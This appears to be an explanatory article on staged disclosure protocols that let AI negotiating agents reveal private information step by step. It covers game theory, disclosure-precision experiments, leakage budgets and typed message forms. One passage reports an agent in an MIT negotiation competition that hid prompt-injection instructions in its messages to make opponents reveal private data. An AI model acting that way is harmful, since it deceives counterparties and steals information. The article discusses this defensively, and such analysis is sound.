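# Structured staged disclosure protocols for cooperating AI agents

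## What staged disclosure is and what problem it addresses

A staged disclosure protocol is an agreed set of message formats and steps that AI agents use to reveal private information one part at a time. Each step specifies what an agent may say and what must happen before the next step. The usual alternative is free conversation, in which an agent acting for a person or firm decides in each message what to tell the other side's agent. The choice matters most when both sides could gain from sharing what they know but could also be harmed by sharing it.

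In an invented example, Arden and Brook are rival makers of factory monitoring systems. Arden is better at sensors and Brook is better at software. A customer offers $1,000,000 for a system that needs both and must be delivered within nine months. Each firm sends an AI agent to find out whether a joint project would be profitable. Each agent holds three private facts.

| | Arden | Brook |
|---|---|---|
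| Cost of its part | $420,000 | $380,000 |
| Least profit it would accept | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Time it needs | 6 months | 8 months |

Arden will therefore take the job for any payment of $470,000 or more, and Brook for $440,000 or more. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each agent would still accept. They total $910,000 and both firms can meet the deadline, so the project is profitable, with $90,000 to divide beyond what the two sides need. But neither agent can calculate this, because each sees only its own column. Each also has reason to keep its column private, because the firms bid against each other for other work, and a rival who knows Arden's costs can bid just below them. In this example, a firm loses $100,000 in later bids if the other side learns all three of its facts and no deal follows.

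If both agents stay silent, nobody gets hurt and nobody gets the $90,000.

If both firms disclose everything and split the surplus evenly, each gains $45,000 when the project pays and loses $100,000 when it doesn't. Full disclosure is then worthwhile only if the chance of a deal is above 100/145, or about 69%. Even that figure is optimistic because it assumes an even split. If Arden's agent discloses its column first, Brook's agent can offer $470,000, keep $530,000, and take the whole surplus.

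Suppose instead that they simply chat. Arden's agent says it can't do the work for less than $530,000, and Brook's agent says $520,000. Both are padding their figures, as any negotiator would, and the claims add up to $1,050,000. This makes a profitable project look unprofitable, so the agents part without a deal.

Staging can turn an expected loss from disclosure into an expected gain. Suppose the agents think the project has a one-half chance of being profitable. Disclosing everything at once is then worth 0.5 × $45,000 − 0.5 × $100,000, an average loss of $27,500 for each firm. Now suppose they first ask each other a yes-or-no question, whether each can deliver in nine months, and discuss costs only if both say yes. If this question stops four in five of the unprofitable projects, and a firm whose talks end there has given away only $5,000 worth of information, the expected value becomes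 0.5 × $45,000 − 0.4 × $5,000 − 0.1 × $100,000, a gain of $10,500. The improvement comes entirely from identifying unprofitable projects before the firms have disclosed much. It also depends on honest answers and on that even split, neither of which can be taken for granted.

The underlying problem is that the same fact can be used both to find a deal that benefits both sides and to work out how much of the benefit one can keep. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) calls these uses value discovery and value capture. Its example is a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's own agent needs the $1,000 figure to know when to walk away, but the seller's agent could use it to judge how far to push. In simulated markets run with ten language models, knowing exact figures sometimes helped and sometimes did real damage. Claude Sonnet 5 agents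 trading goods realised 86% of the possible gains when they knew each other's exact valuations, against 72% when they knew only each other's rankings. In an auction, exact figures reduced the share realised by Claude Opus 5.5 agents from about 95% to 64%. The experimenters wrote this information into the agents' prompts, so the results concern how agents use it, not how they choose to reveal it.

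### The vocabulary

An agent's *type* is everything it knows privately that matters to the outcome. Arden's type is its entire column in the table. An agent's *counterpart* is the other agent in the exchange, which may have different interests.

A *message* is one transmission in an agreed or free form, such as "delivery in nine months: yes". A *convention* is the shared understanding of what that message means and what the recipient should do with it. If Arden takes "delivery" to mean crates leaving the warehouse and Brook takes it to mean a system running in the customer's plant, they are answering different questions when they both say yes. A *stage* is one step of the protocol, with its permitted messages and the condition for moving on. The delivery question is a stage, and the agents move on if both answer yes.

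*Cheap talk* consists of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked by the recipient. Arden's claim that it needs $530,000 is cheap talk. *Verifiable disclosure* relies on evidence that cannot be false, though its holder can withhold it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) follows the standard formal treatment, in which an agent discloses a set of possible types that must include its true type, so it can be vague but cannot lie. An auditor's letter that puts Arden's cost between $400,000 and $450,000 is one such disclosure, and a later letter could narrow the range.

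Evidence that proves one fact tends to reveal others too. In an example DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted from earlier work on the causes of war, two countries dispute territory, and the first does not know whether the second has a strong army. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. A sneak attack is not worthwhile while the first country has to guess between the two places, but it becomes worthwhile after an inspection. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out. If the first country already thought strength unlikely, it offers too little, and the two fight a war that honest information would have prevented. Arden's position is similar if the only document that proves its cost also lists its suppliers. In such cases, a protocol that can separate the two facts has an advantage over all-or-nothing disclosure.

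An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. When agents have private information, the relevant version is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every agent does the best it can on average, given the types its counterparts might have. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Suppose that Arden and Brook can disclose only everything or nothing. If Brook alone discloses, Arden will offer it exactly $440,000, which leaves Brook no better off than without a deal and exposed if the talks collapse. Arden faces the same problem if it alone discloses. Mutual silence is therefore an equilibrium, and the two agents forgo $90,000 in gains.

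*Incentive compatibility* is the property that no agent gains by misreporting its type. Write *t* for an agent's true type and *s* for any other type it might claim. The condition is that

expected payoff from reporting *t* ≥ expected payoff from reporting *s*, for an agent whose type is *t*,

and it must hold for every *t* and *s*, on the assumption that the others report truthfully. A natural-looking rule for the joint project fails it. Let each agent report its reservation value and let the two split whatever remains of the $1,000,000. With honest reports the remainder is $90,000, and Arden receives $470,000 plus half of that, or $515,000. If Arden reports $500,000 instead, the remainder shrinks to $60,000 but Arden receives $530,000. It has earned $15,000 by lying. Arden does not know Brook's figure, so a large lie risks killing the deal, but that only limits how much it pads. Brook can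 do the same arithmetic, which is how the friendly chat ended at $1,050,000.

### How far the agents' interests diverge

How much of this machinery a designer needs depends on what the two agents want.

If Arden and Brook were two divisions of one company, their agents would share a goal. It would not matter to either agent which division booked the profit, so neither would have a reason to pad its claims. They would still need to ask each other the right questions in a usable form, without too much detail. Agreeing on what "delivery" means would do most of what they need from a protocol.

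The two firms in this example have partly divergent goals, as is usual in trade. Both want the project if it is profitable, but each wants the larger share of the profit. Most of the difficulty in designing a protocol comes from this conflict, because it gives the agents good reason to slant what they say even though they also have good reason to talk.

The counterpart may also be hostile. Brook's agent might have no interest in the project and only be after Arden's cost figures. It might also attack Arden's agent directly. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in a competition at MIT. According to the French technology site Clubic, one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that pushed its opponent to hand over private information, a technique known as prompt injection. One agent's success is weak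 evidence of how common the technique is, but better evidence that it works. Such instructions can be hidden in free-form messages, which use unrestricted natural language, but not in a field that accepts only yes or no.

Arden's agent usually cannot tell at first whether it is dealing with an ordinary rival or a thief. Small early disclosures limit the loss if it guesses wrong, but they are a weak test of the other side's intentions, because a patient thief will answer the delivery question politely and wait for Arden's agent to disclose its costs.

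### Where the ideas come from

Ideas about staged disclosure protocols come from at least three literatures, none of which covers the whole subject. The term "staged disclosure protocol" is not the established name of a field.

One is the design of message languages for software agents. Early projects each invented their own. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes the first significant language meant for use across projects, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which was developed by a research consortium under ARPA, the US defence research agency. Its central idea is to separate what a message is about from what the sender is doing with it. Each message opens with a "performative", a label such as *ask-one* (send a single answer) or *subscribe* (keep sending answers as they change). Other fields name the receiver, the language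 of the content and the vocabulary it assumes. In one sample message, an agent asks a stock server for the price of IBM shares. The software that carries the messages ignores the content, except to find where it begins and ends. Finin and colleagues hoped that others would build negotiation on top of these labels, but they focused on agents that had knowledge and wanted to share it.

A successor standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), a Geneva association of companies and universities, defined what the labels commit a sender to. An agent may *inform* another of something only if it believes the statement is true, intends the receiver to believe it, and does not already think the receiver knows whether it is true. The receiver may then conclude that the sender believes the statement. According to the standard, whether the receiver should believe it too depends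 on how far it trusts the sender.

So an agent that follows the standard is sincere by definition. It may not mislead, but it can send a *refuse* message if it does not want to reveal whether it believes something. According to a footnote to two neighbouring labels, *confirm* and *disconfirm*, an agent might want to be insincere to protect confidential information, but such cases are "beyond the current scope of this specification". Arden and Brook are in that situation. The standard gives them a way to exchange claims about cost but no reason to make the claims true. Outsiders could not enforce the sincerity rule either, because it concerns what a program believes, and no message shows that. Present-day message standards for agents still have to specify how agents exchange claims, whether or not they also give agents a reason to be truthful.

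Economists had already studied the motives for disclosing information. A person deciding alone can never lose by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn. Erdogan and colleagues trace this result to David Blackwell in 1953 and contrast it with situations where several parties respond to one another. In those situations, disclosure changes what everyone does and can leave the group worse off. Paul Milgrom, Sanford Grossman and others began the study of verifiable disclosure in the early 1980s. A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite from the same period, which DiGiovanni and Clifton take as a classic case, shows that when a buyer and a seller each have private values, there may be no incentive-compatible bargaining rule that completes every worthwhile trade. Changing the formula for splitting the $1,000,000 does not solve this problem without something more, such as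 evidence or binding commitments.

Cooperative AI, the third source, is the study of how to get AI systems to reach outcomes that are good for all parties. Its distinctive question is what software can do that human negotiators cannot. For example, a program can show its counterpart how it works, or commit to revealing a fact only if the other side has made the same commitment. DiGiovanni and Clifton develop the theory of these conditional commitments, but grant that present systems lack the abilities it assumes.

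### Agents that already bargain for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees closed 186 real sales in plain language with no set protocol, which shows that free conversation can work well enough among colleagues with few secrets. Companies are now looking at harder cases. The Financial Times reported in October that Anthropic is consulting law firms on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests (*Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*, 2026). According to the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit's account of the report, the company is considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance, and how it should judge whether other AI systems are reliable without becoming more and more suspicious.

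Another idea under consideration is a digitally signed document that verifies a user's instructions and objectives, along with the rules the agent must follow. This would make disclosure verifiable, but it has the inspectors' problem, because a counterpart who could read the whole document would learn the user's objectives as well as the agent's authority. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, so these are ideas under discussion rather than a settled design.

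Whoever designs a protocol for Arden and Brook has to decide, roughly in this order:

1. how much each agent must learn to do its part, and what it should never see;
2. which message forms the agents will use, and who besides them must be able to read the messages;
3. which facts come first, and who speaks first;
4. what makes a truthful answer pay when nobody can check it;
5. which claims need evidence, and when to show it;
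6. whether an agent should disclose only once its counterpart has bound itself to something in return;
7. how to test the whole arrangement, including against a counterpart that cheats, before either firm relies on it.

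## Deciding how much each agent should learn

A disclosure is *task-sufficient* if it lets the recipient do its part of the task. Usually many disclosures are task-sufficient, and the designer wants the one that reveals the least about anything else. The designer can find it by starting from what the recipient has to do next and working back to what it must know. The list of what Brook's agent must know might look like this.

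| What Brook's agent must do | What is enough | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to keep talking | Whether Arden can deliver in nine months | The fact that Arden needs only six |
| Decide whether to discuss price | Whether the two reservation values total $1,000,000 or less | Arden's reservation value |
| Accept or reject an offer | The payment offered to Brook | Arden's cost and least profit |
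| Plan the software work | The date the sensors arrive | Arden's factory schedule |

Neither agent alone can answer the question about reservation values, so someone both firms trust has to see the two figures and report only yes or no.

Swapping conclusions instead of facts looks like a cheaper way to get the same protection, but a conclusion can reveal too little or too much. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example of too little. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse sent. If both types are equally likely, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50% whatever it has seen, so exchanging estimates tells them nothing. Exchanging the connector types settles the question. Chu and Shen measure what a message format loses as

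uncertainty about the answer given the messages − uncertainty given all the evidence.

In the connector case, the loss is one full bit, the difference between a 50% chance of being right and certainty. In a version of the task that added capacity and temperature limits, pooling the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read the specifications themselves got all 60 right.

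An estimate can also reveal the exact private value behind it. Suppose Arden thinks Brook's reservation value is equally likely to be any whole number of thousands from $401,000 to $600,000. The project is profitable if Brook's figure is $530,000 or less, which covers 130 of the 200 possibilities, so Arden's agent honestly reports a 65% chance of a profitable deal. If Brook's agent knows what Arden assumed, it can work backwards to Arden's exact reservation value of $470,000.

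A sender can often send much less if the recipient first says what it needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual of yes-or-no service decisions. With 1,024 entries, naming the code takes ten bits and the reply takes one, while a sender that doesn't know the code has to supply all 1,024 answers. In their runs with smaller manuals and messages of at most 64 tokens (the word fragments that models read), agents that asked first got 100 of 100 cases right, against 74 when the manual's holder sent what it could without knowing the question. This advantage disappeared when a compact encoding fitted the whole manual into one message. But Chu and Shen were studying accuracy, and a sender with secrets needs to avoid handing over the whole manual. Asking also has a drawback, since the question tells the manual's holder what has gone wrong.

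### How exact the facts should be

Once the designer has the right list of facts, they have to decide how precise each one should be. Erdogan and colleagues varied this precision in simulated markets where agents traded several resources, bargained over one good or took part in auctions. At the lowest of three levels of detail, an agent knew only its own values. Coarse disclosure added a ranking or a yes-or-no fact about the others, and full disclosure added their exact figures. In bargaining, the coarse fact was whether the buyer valued the good at more than it cost the seller. Arden and Brook need to answer much the same question before they discuss price.

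Fuller disclosure had opposite effects even on two models from the same company. In trades of two resources, moving from coarse to full disclosure cut the gains of GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised those of GPT-6 Luna agents from 68.9% to 79.0%.

One set of values from the experiment shows how sharing exact values can do harm. Agent A holds two units of X and one of Y, and values a unit of X at 40 and a unit of Y at 60. Agent B holds one X and two Y, and values them at 90 and 10. If A gives two X for two Y, A gains 40 and B gains 160, and the total of 200 is the highest possible in this market. But if A knows B's values, it could demand both of B's Y for a single X. That doubles A's gain to 80 and still leaves B 70 better off, although the total falls to 150. If A knew only that B preferred X, it couldn't be sure B would accept. Had B valued X at 55 and Y at 45,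 the same trade would have left B 35 worse off, and B would have had good reason to refuse.

Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while lowering the total gain. In markets that gave the second agent more room for such offers, GPT-6 Sol agents made 0.63 of them per negotiation under coarse disclosure and 1.50 under full disclosure. With full disclosure, the second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, while the first agent's fell by about twice as much, 22.5 points. GPT-6 Luna agents also made more extractive counteroffers, but their total gain still rose because they had realised so little of the available gain with rankings alone.

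In bargaining, counting only completed deals could make harmful disclosure look like an improvement. When agents had six messages to bargain in, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100%, but the average deal fell from 0.89 to 0.17 on a scale where an even split scores 1.

In more complicated trades, with ten resources, full disclosure beat coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models because a ranking no longer gave the agents enough information to find the best exchange. Full disclosure also worked better when the exact values went to a mediator, which proposed a trade that each side could only accept or reject. The four models tested this way came close to the maximum total gain, in the same markets where coarse disclosure had worked better for direct negotiation. The mediator could use the figures to find a good trade without the two bargainers seeing them.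 This supports giving Arden's and Brook's figures to a third party, if the firms can find one they trust.

Erdogan and colleagues conclude that agents need enough information to identify useful actions, and that designers should judge any further detail by its effect on the outcome. Their games had known values and explicit goals, and their error bars reflect differences between markets, not between repeated runs of a model. The results therefore support testing one's own agents at two or three levels of detail more than they predict which level will work best.

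### When an agent says too little

A designer determined to reduce disclosure can withhold information the recipient needs. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who asked a shop's agent to return some items and cancel a garden hose from a pending order. The shop could cancel only the entire order. One GPT-4o agent explained this, and the customer left the order alone. Another GPT-4o agent, which had to write out private reasoning before each step, didn't mention the rule and asked the customer to confirm the cancellation. The customer confirmed without knowing that the entire order would be cancelled.

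Making agents reason privately did not reliably help. GPT-4.1's chance of completing a task in both of two independent attempts fell from 63% to 52% on retail tasks but rose from 31% to 41% on airline tasks. All five models in the study are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the kind of mistake.

Li and colleagues tested whether missing facts caused the failures by inserting facts from successful conversations into failed ones from two of the models. They added the facts at the user's last decision before the agent changed any records, then let the conversation continue. This corrected the agent's first wrong change in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the reply longer. But the share of tasks that ended correctly was nearly the same, at 20% and 19%. The omissions affected what the agent did next, but they were only one reason the tasks failed. A short instruction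 to disclose what the user needed raised the success rate of GPT-4o agents with compulsory reasoning from 52.3% to 57.6%.

Li and colleagues looked for five kinds of information: corrections of the user's mistaken beliefs, available options, constraints, consequences, and relevant facts that the agent had looked up without being asked. Corrections and constraints were missing most often. Unlike a shop's agent dealing with a customer, Arden's agent has good reason to hide some of these things from Brook's, but the five kinds are still a useful check on the list of what the recipient needs. For example, if Arden's sensors fail below freezing, Brook will write the wrong software unless somebody tells it.

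### Minimum-Necessary Communication

In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) present Minimum-Necessary Communication, a procedure that software can use to find the least revealing disclosure that is still sufficient. Their main example is scheduling a meeting. A worker agent knows when its user is available and why she is busy at other times, but a coordinator agent needs only a time when she can attend. Suppose she has dialysis on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings.

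The procedure begins with a contract that sets six limits on the disclosure.

| Part of the contract | In the meeting example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Scheduling this meeting |
| Recipient | The coordinator |
| Fields | Whether a slot is feasible, and which slot the worker selects |
| Lifetime | One turn |
| Onward uses | No forwarding |
| Memory | No storage |

The application that runs the agents, or whoever sets its policy, issues the contract. The recipient has no say in the contract, because otherwise the coordinator could authorise itself to read the whole calendar.

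The application then draws up a finite list of candidate messages for the worker to send. Here there are four: her full availability with the reasons, a summary without the reasons, an answer about whether a particular slot works, and one slot of the worker's choosing. A validator removes every candidate that breaks the contract or leaves the coordinator unable to do its job. It removes the full explanation because that contains forbidden fields. It also rightly removes the summary, since three blocked mornings a week on alternate days may be enough for someone to guess the reason even without the word "dialysis". *InferPriv* (2026), a benchmark of assistants built on frontier models, found that leakage through such indirect cues substantially exceeded outright disclosure. Prompting the assistants to protect privacy reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

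From the candidates that remain, the procedure picks the least risky:

choose *d* from *D* to minimise *R*(*d*; *H*, *Z*), subject to *d* being permitted and sufficient.

*D* is the list of candidates, *R* is the estimated risk, *H* is the record of earlier disclosures, and *Z* is what the public already knows. If the coordinator needs only one workable time, the worker might send "Tuesday at 2 p.m." If the coordinator has to find a time that suits five people, one slot may not be enough, and the worker will have to answer questions about particular slots.

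"Minimum" therefore means the least risky sufficient message on a list that somebody wrote, so a safer message that nobody thought of cannot be chosen. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, offer one way to fill out the list. They had a language model write nine versions of each private message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability, and asked 169 people which versions they would be comfortable having shared. For Arden, the two scales might be how exact a cost figure is and how clearly it points to a supplier. Guo and colleagues also found that people became warier of identifying details and agreed with one another less when an AI agent did the sharing. A single risk ranking will therefore suit some users badly.

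The contract stays attached to the message after it arrives. A program called a reference monitor checks each attempt to forward, log, store or retrieve the message against the contract's terms. If the coordinator writes a new message based on the old one, the new contract may keep or tighten the original limits but never loosen them. It cannot add fields or recipients, extend the lifetime, or permit storage that the original forbade.

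All this assumes that the monitor sees every operation, which is reasonable inside one company's system. But Arden's monitor cannot stop Brook's agent from copying a figure into Brook's own files. Between rivals, limits on onward use require a host that both firms trust or an agreement that a court would enforce. Without either, a firm has to protect its information mainly by choosing what to send.

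A coordinator that can ask about one slot at a time can rebuild the calendar by asking often enough. To prevent this, a history-aware version of the procedure charges each message for the risk it adds:

charge = max(0, estimated risk after the message − estimated risk before it).

Each charge must stay within a per-message limit, and their total must stay within a cumulative budget. Suppose the estimated risk that the coordinator guesses the reason starts at 0.10. Ruling out Monday morning raises it to 0.18, ruling out Wednesday morning raises it to 0.35, and ruling out Friday would raise it to 0.60. The charges are therefore 0.08, 0.17 and 0.25. With a budget of 0.40, the worker can answer about Monday and Wednesday but not about Friday. A later message that lowered the estimated risk would not restore any of the budget.

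When no candidate disclosure is sufficient without revealing too much, the worker can pass the private calculation to a trusted broker that returns only an authorised result, decline to answer, or ask its user for approval. Declining also reveals information. If the worker has ruled out two mornings and then declines to answer about Friday, the coordinator can infer nearly as much as an answer would have told it.

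### What the restrictions achieve and what they cost

An observer can guess some secrets from the result that the agents make public, and no message format can prevent that. *Excess leakage* is how much better an observer guesses a secret from the agents' messages than from the public result alone:

excess leakage = accuracy with the messages and the result − accuracy with the result alone.

If an observer correctly guesses the user's reason in 30% of cases from the meeting time alone and in 50% after also reading the messages, the excess leakage is 0.20.

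Xu and colleagues tested their procedure on 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private constraints have to coordinate. They used three small older models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), for a total of 600 runs per policy. They measured leakage using the most successful of five simulated attackers, one of which could also see refusals and budget decisions. In a separate test, they measured scope violations, the share of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding or storage, that went through.

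| Policy | Task success | Excess leakage | Scope violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0.373 | 0.326 | 0.976 |
| Rewrite the text only | 0.325 | 0.063 | 0.999 |
| Reference monitor only | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.008 |
| Send a fixed receipt only | 0.528 | 0.035 | 0.954 |
| Minimum-Necessary Communication | 0.567 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| The same with a budget | 0.473 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| The same with a budget and a broker | 0.378 | 0.017 | 0.003 |

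The full procedure beats sharing everything on all three measures, but simpler parts of it account for much of the gain. A format that allowed only a short receipt leaked no more at the first disclosure than the full procedure did, and a reference monitor on its own stopped nearly all the forbidden later uses. The full procedure's advantage is that it does both, with somewhat higher task success than either part alone. The 0.999 figure for rewriting follows almost by definition, because rewriting a message does not stop anyone from forwarding it.

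Surprisingly, agents did worse at their tasks when they shared everything, possibly because small models miss the relevant fact in a long message. Chu and Shen saw a mild case of this when they gave a 27-billion-parameter model a complete 1,024-entry manual and the code to look up. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, compared with 25 of 25 when it received only the entry it needed. With more room to reason, it got all 25 right from the full manual. Sharing everything might therefore reduce task success less for stronger models.

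Tighter budgets reduce task success as well as leakage. When Xu and colleagues tightened the budget from 1.0 to 0.1, excess leakage fell from 0.048 to 0.012 and task success fell from 0.567 to 0.421. Agents declined to act in 25% of runs, up from 5%.

The paper's tables give different figures for how much the budget lowers success. In the main comparison, the version with a budget has a success rate of 0.473 and excess leakage of 0.026. In the runs that varied the budget, the chosen setting of 0.5 has a success rate of 0.548 and leakage of 0.035. The second result comes from runs that sent 7.8% of tasks to a broker, and the first from runs that sent none. That probably doesn't explain the higher success rate, because adding a broker lowered success in the main comparison. The paper does not explain the difference. If the higher success rate is correct, the budget had no benefit on these tasks,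 because the version without a budget leaked the same 0.035 and succeeded slightly more often.

The broker improved results only on some tasks. Xu and colleagues built another 400 cases in which the recipient often needed evidence derived from private facts, so a bare receipt was not always enough. In those cases, adding a broker to the version with a budget raised task success from 0.641 to 0.804 and lowered the rate of forbidden disclosures from 0.029 to 0.016. On the MAGPIE scenarios, adding the broker lowered task success from 0.473 to 0.378. The coordinator often could not fit the broker's result into its plans.

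### Measuring a budget in bits

A risk score of 0.5 has no obvious meaning outside the system that produced it. Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, set their budgets in a unit that does. They ask how much a message improves an attacker's best guess:

leakage in bits = log₂(chance that the best guess is right after the message ÷ chance before it).

Each bit leaked doubles the chance that the best guess is right. Suppose Arden considers 200 reservation values equally likely for Brook, and a trusted third party tells Arden that the project is profitable. That leaves 130 possibilities, so the chance that Arden's best guess is right rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 130, a leak of 0.62 bits. Learning that the project is not profitable would leave 70 possibilities and leak 1.5 bits, while learning Brook's exact figure would leak 7.6 bits.

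A budget in bits should be judged against the size of the secret. Four bits can raise Arden's chance of guessing Brook's figure sixteenfold, which would still leave it at only 8%. But if the secret is which of twelve months Brook will be short of staff, four bits are more than enough to reveal it completely.

OCELOT is a program that sits between an agent and everyone it communicates with. A language model marks the sensitive parts of each outgoing message and proposes whether to send each fact unchanged, make it vaguer, replace it with a standard phrase, black it out or drop it. A separate rule-based program, which treats the model's output as untrusted, then looks up how much of a budget that treatment uses for that kind of fact. It multiplies this amount by 1 for a service that must have the information, by 2 for a recipient that is merely curious and by 4 for a hostile one. If the result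 exceeds the available budget, the rule-based program tries a more restrictive treatment.

Xie and Li illustrate this with an agent that books a flight on a budget of 4.0 bits. The agent gives the search site no personal details because the site needs none. The airline needs the passenger's name and date of birth, which count as 1.2 and 1.4 bits, for a total of 2.6, so the booking goes through. Sending the same two facts to a hostile recipient would count as 10.4 bits, and the program would block it.

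The number of bits a disclosure uses depends on the kind of fact and how the program treats it, not on what the fact turns out to be. Otherwise, an agent's silence could reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. If "yes" used 0.62 bits and "no" used 1.5, an agent with one bit left could only ever say yes, so its silence would mean no.

Xie and Li prove that the total recorded leakage never exceeds the budget, whatever the language model does, but not that it matches what an attacker learns. They estimated leakage by having language models guess the secrets. When two stronger models did the guessing, the recorded leakage was at least as high as the actual leakage in 92.1% of releases, short of their 95% target. Adding a safety margin and a second check raised this to 95.3%.

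On Xie and Li's own set of 500 synthetic tasks, OCELOT leaked an average of 0.31 bits per task and completed 91.3% of tasks. CaMeL, an earlier defence that either releases a fact in full or blocks it, leaked 0.52 bits and completed 62.3%. Another earlier system with the same restriction, run with an added budget, leaked 1.42 bits and completed 78.4%. The trained language model appears to have contributed more to OCELOT's gain on these tasks than the ability to send vaguer versions of facts, which Xie and Li credit with most of it. When fixed rules replaced the model, OCELOT could still send vaguer versions, but leakage rose to 1.07 bits and task success fell to 81.9%. On 200 human-written tasks, the complete system leaked 0.61 bits and completed 85.4%.

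These leakage figures exclude what the agent tells services that need the information, such as the airline. That is sensible for booking flights, but in a negotiation the counterpart both needs the information and is the party most likely to exploit it, so a firm in Arden's position would have to count those disclosures too. Xie and Li's budget also doesn't restrict how a recipient uses a fact, whereas Xu and colleagues' contracts do where a monitor can enforce them.

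Neither approach fully deals with the information an agent can give away through its choice of words. If Arden's agent writes "yes, no problem" when the firm has three months to spare and plain "yes" when it has a week, Brook's agent can learn to tell the two situations apart, even though Arden's agent has only answered the delivery question. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) addresses this by restricting how an agent chooses among the valid wordings of a message it is allowed to send.

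## Choosing message formats that agents can use and people can read

One way to stop an agent leaking information through its choice of words is to have it fill in a form and let ordinary software write the message. The agent can then say only what the form's designer foresaw, so the designer has to decide what the agent should be able to say.

### A form for the joint project

Arden and Brook could start with four fields.

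| Field | Permitted entries | What it tells the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Act | ask, answer, confirm, decline | What the sender is doing |
| Fact | delivery, budget, cold | What the message is about |
| Value | yes, no | The content of an answer |
| Status | provisional, final | Whether the sender may still change it |

The *delivery* field records whether a firm can do its part within nine months. *Budget* records whether the two reservation values total $1,000,000 or less, a question the trusted third party answers. *Cold* records whether Arden's sensors work below freezing. These fields are typed, which means each accepts only one kind of entry, here an item from a list. The reservation values need a numeric field, so each firm sends its figure to the third party on a separate form that the other firm never sees.

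The act field serves the same purpose as KQML's performatives. *Confirm* repeats an answer back with the same value and status, so the first sender can catch a misreading before either firm acts on it. The form also limits which acts can follow a given act.

| After receiving | An agent may send |
|---|---|
| ask | An answer or a decline, about the same fact |
| answer | A confirm, or the same question once more |
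| confirm | A changed answer, if the earlier one was provisional |
| decline | Nothing further about that fact |

Agents can fail without these limits. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents trying to find a 20-minute meeting slot. All five were free at 8 a.m. on the fourth day. Four voted yes in plain English, and the fifth replied only with the day and time. The agent tracking the votes treated the slot as still undecided, and the talks ended without a meeting. When the agents had to vote with ones and zeros, they agreed on that slot in the third round.

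A validator is a program that checks each message before it is sent. Arden's would check that the required fields are present, that every entry is on its list, that the current stage allows this act and this fact, and that the message replies to the open question. It would add a message number and a time, so that nobody could pass off an old answer as a new one. Then it would send the message, always with the same spelling and field order.

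An agent will eventually need to say something that doesn't fit the form. For example, if Arden can deliver in nine months only if the customer supplies the mounting brackets, neither "yes" nor "no" is right. The safest rule is to block the message, return a fixed error code to the agent that wrote it, let it try once more, and refer the problem to a person at its own firm if that fails. If the case is likely to recur, the two firms can add an entry such as *conditional* to the next version of the form. Adding a field marked "other" would be quicker, but it would allow free-form messages again, along with everything the form was meant to keep out.

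### What existing standards settle

Published standards leave most of this work to the designer. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data sources, while Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) handles communication between agents. A2A gives each agent a machine-readable card listing its capabilities and each task a status, such as submitted, in progress, completed or failed. Two agents can therefore agree that a task has failed, but A2A does not define the terms they use to describe the task, such as "delivery".

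Mackay (2026), in *Agent Action Compression Protocol (AACP) Version 1.4*, argues that neither standard specifies what agents say inside the messages they use to coordinate, and proposes a vocabulary for it. An AACP message starts with one of twelve verbs, such as FETCH or MERGE, and one of seven business areas, such as HR or LEGAL. Named fields then give details such as the record wanted, the period it covers and the agent that should receive the result. The proposal is an independent developer's draft and expires in December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

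In Mackay's own benchmarks, four models completed all five test workflows using these messages, and the messages for a four-step payroll job took 185 tokens, compared with 240 in English. The draft doesn't report a success rate for the same workflows in English, so these results show that models can follow the format, but not that they follow it better than English instructions.

AACP was designed for agents working for one organisation, and it would need changes before rivals could use it. It has no verbs for making an offer or declining to answer. The validator must let messages with unknown verbs or fields through with only a warning, so that older software can cope with newer vocabulary. That rule is sensible for payroll, but between Arden and Brook it would let an agent add a field called "lowest_price" and send it. The draft also forbids putting financial records in the fields and recommends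 pointing to a protected data store instead, which is in effect the separate form for reservation values.

### Making the words mean the same thing

Every message could pass both firms' validators even if the firms understood its terms differently, so the form needs a dictionary that both accept. The entry for *delivery* must specify what counts as finished (a system running in the customer's plant), when the nine months begin, how sure the sender must be before answering "yes", and what the recipient may do with the answer.

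That last item is easy to forget. Suppose Arden's agent answers "yes, provisional", meaning it hasn't found a problem so far, and Brook takes this as permission to book its engineers. If Arden later says no, Brook has wasted its money even though both agents used the form correctly.

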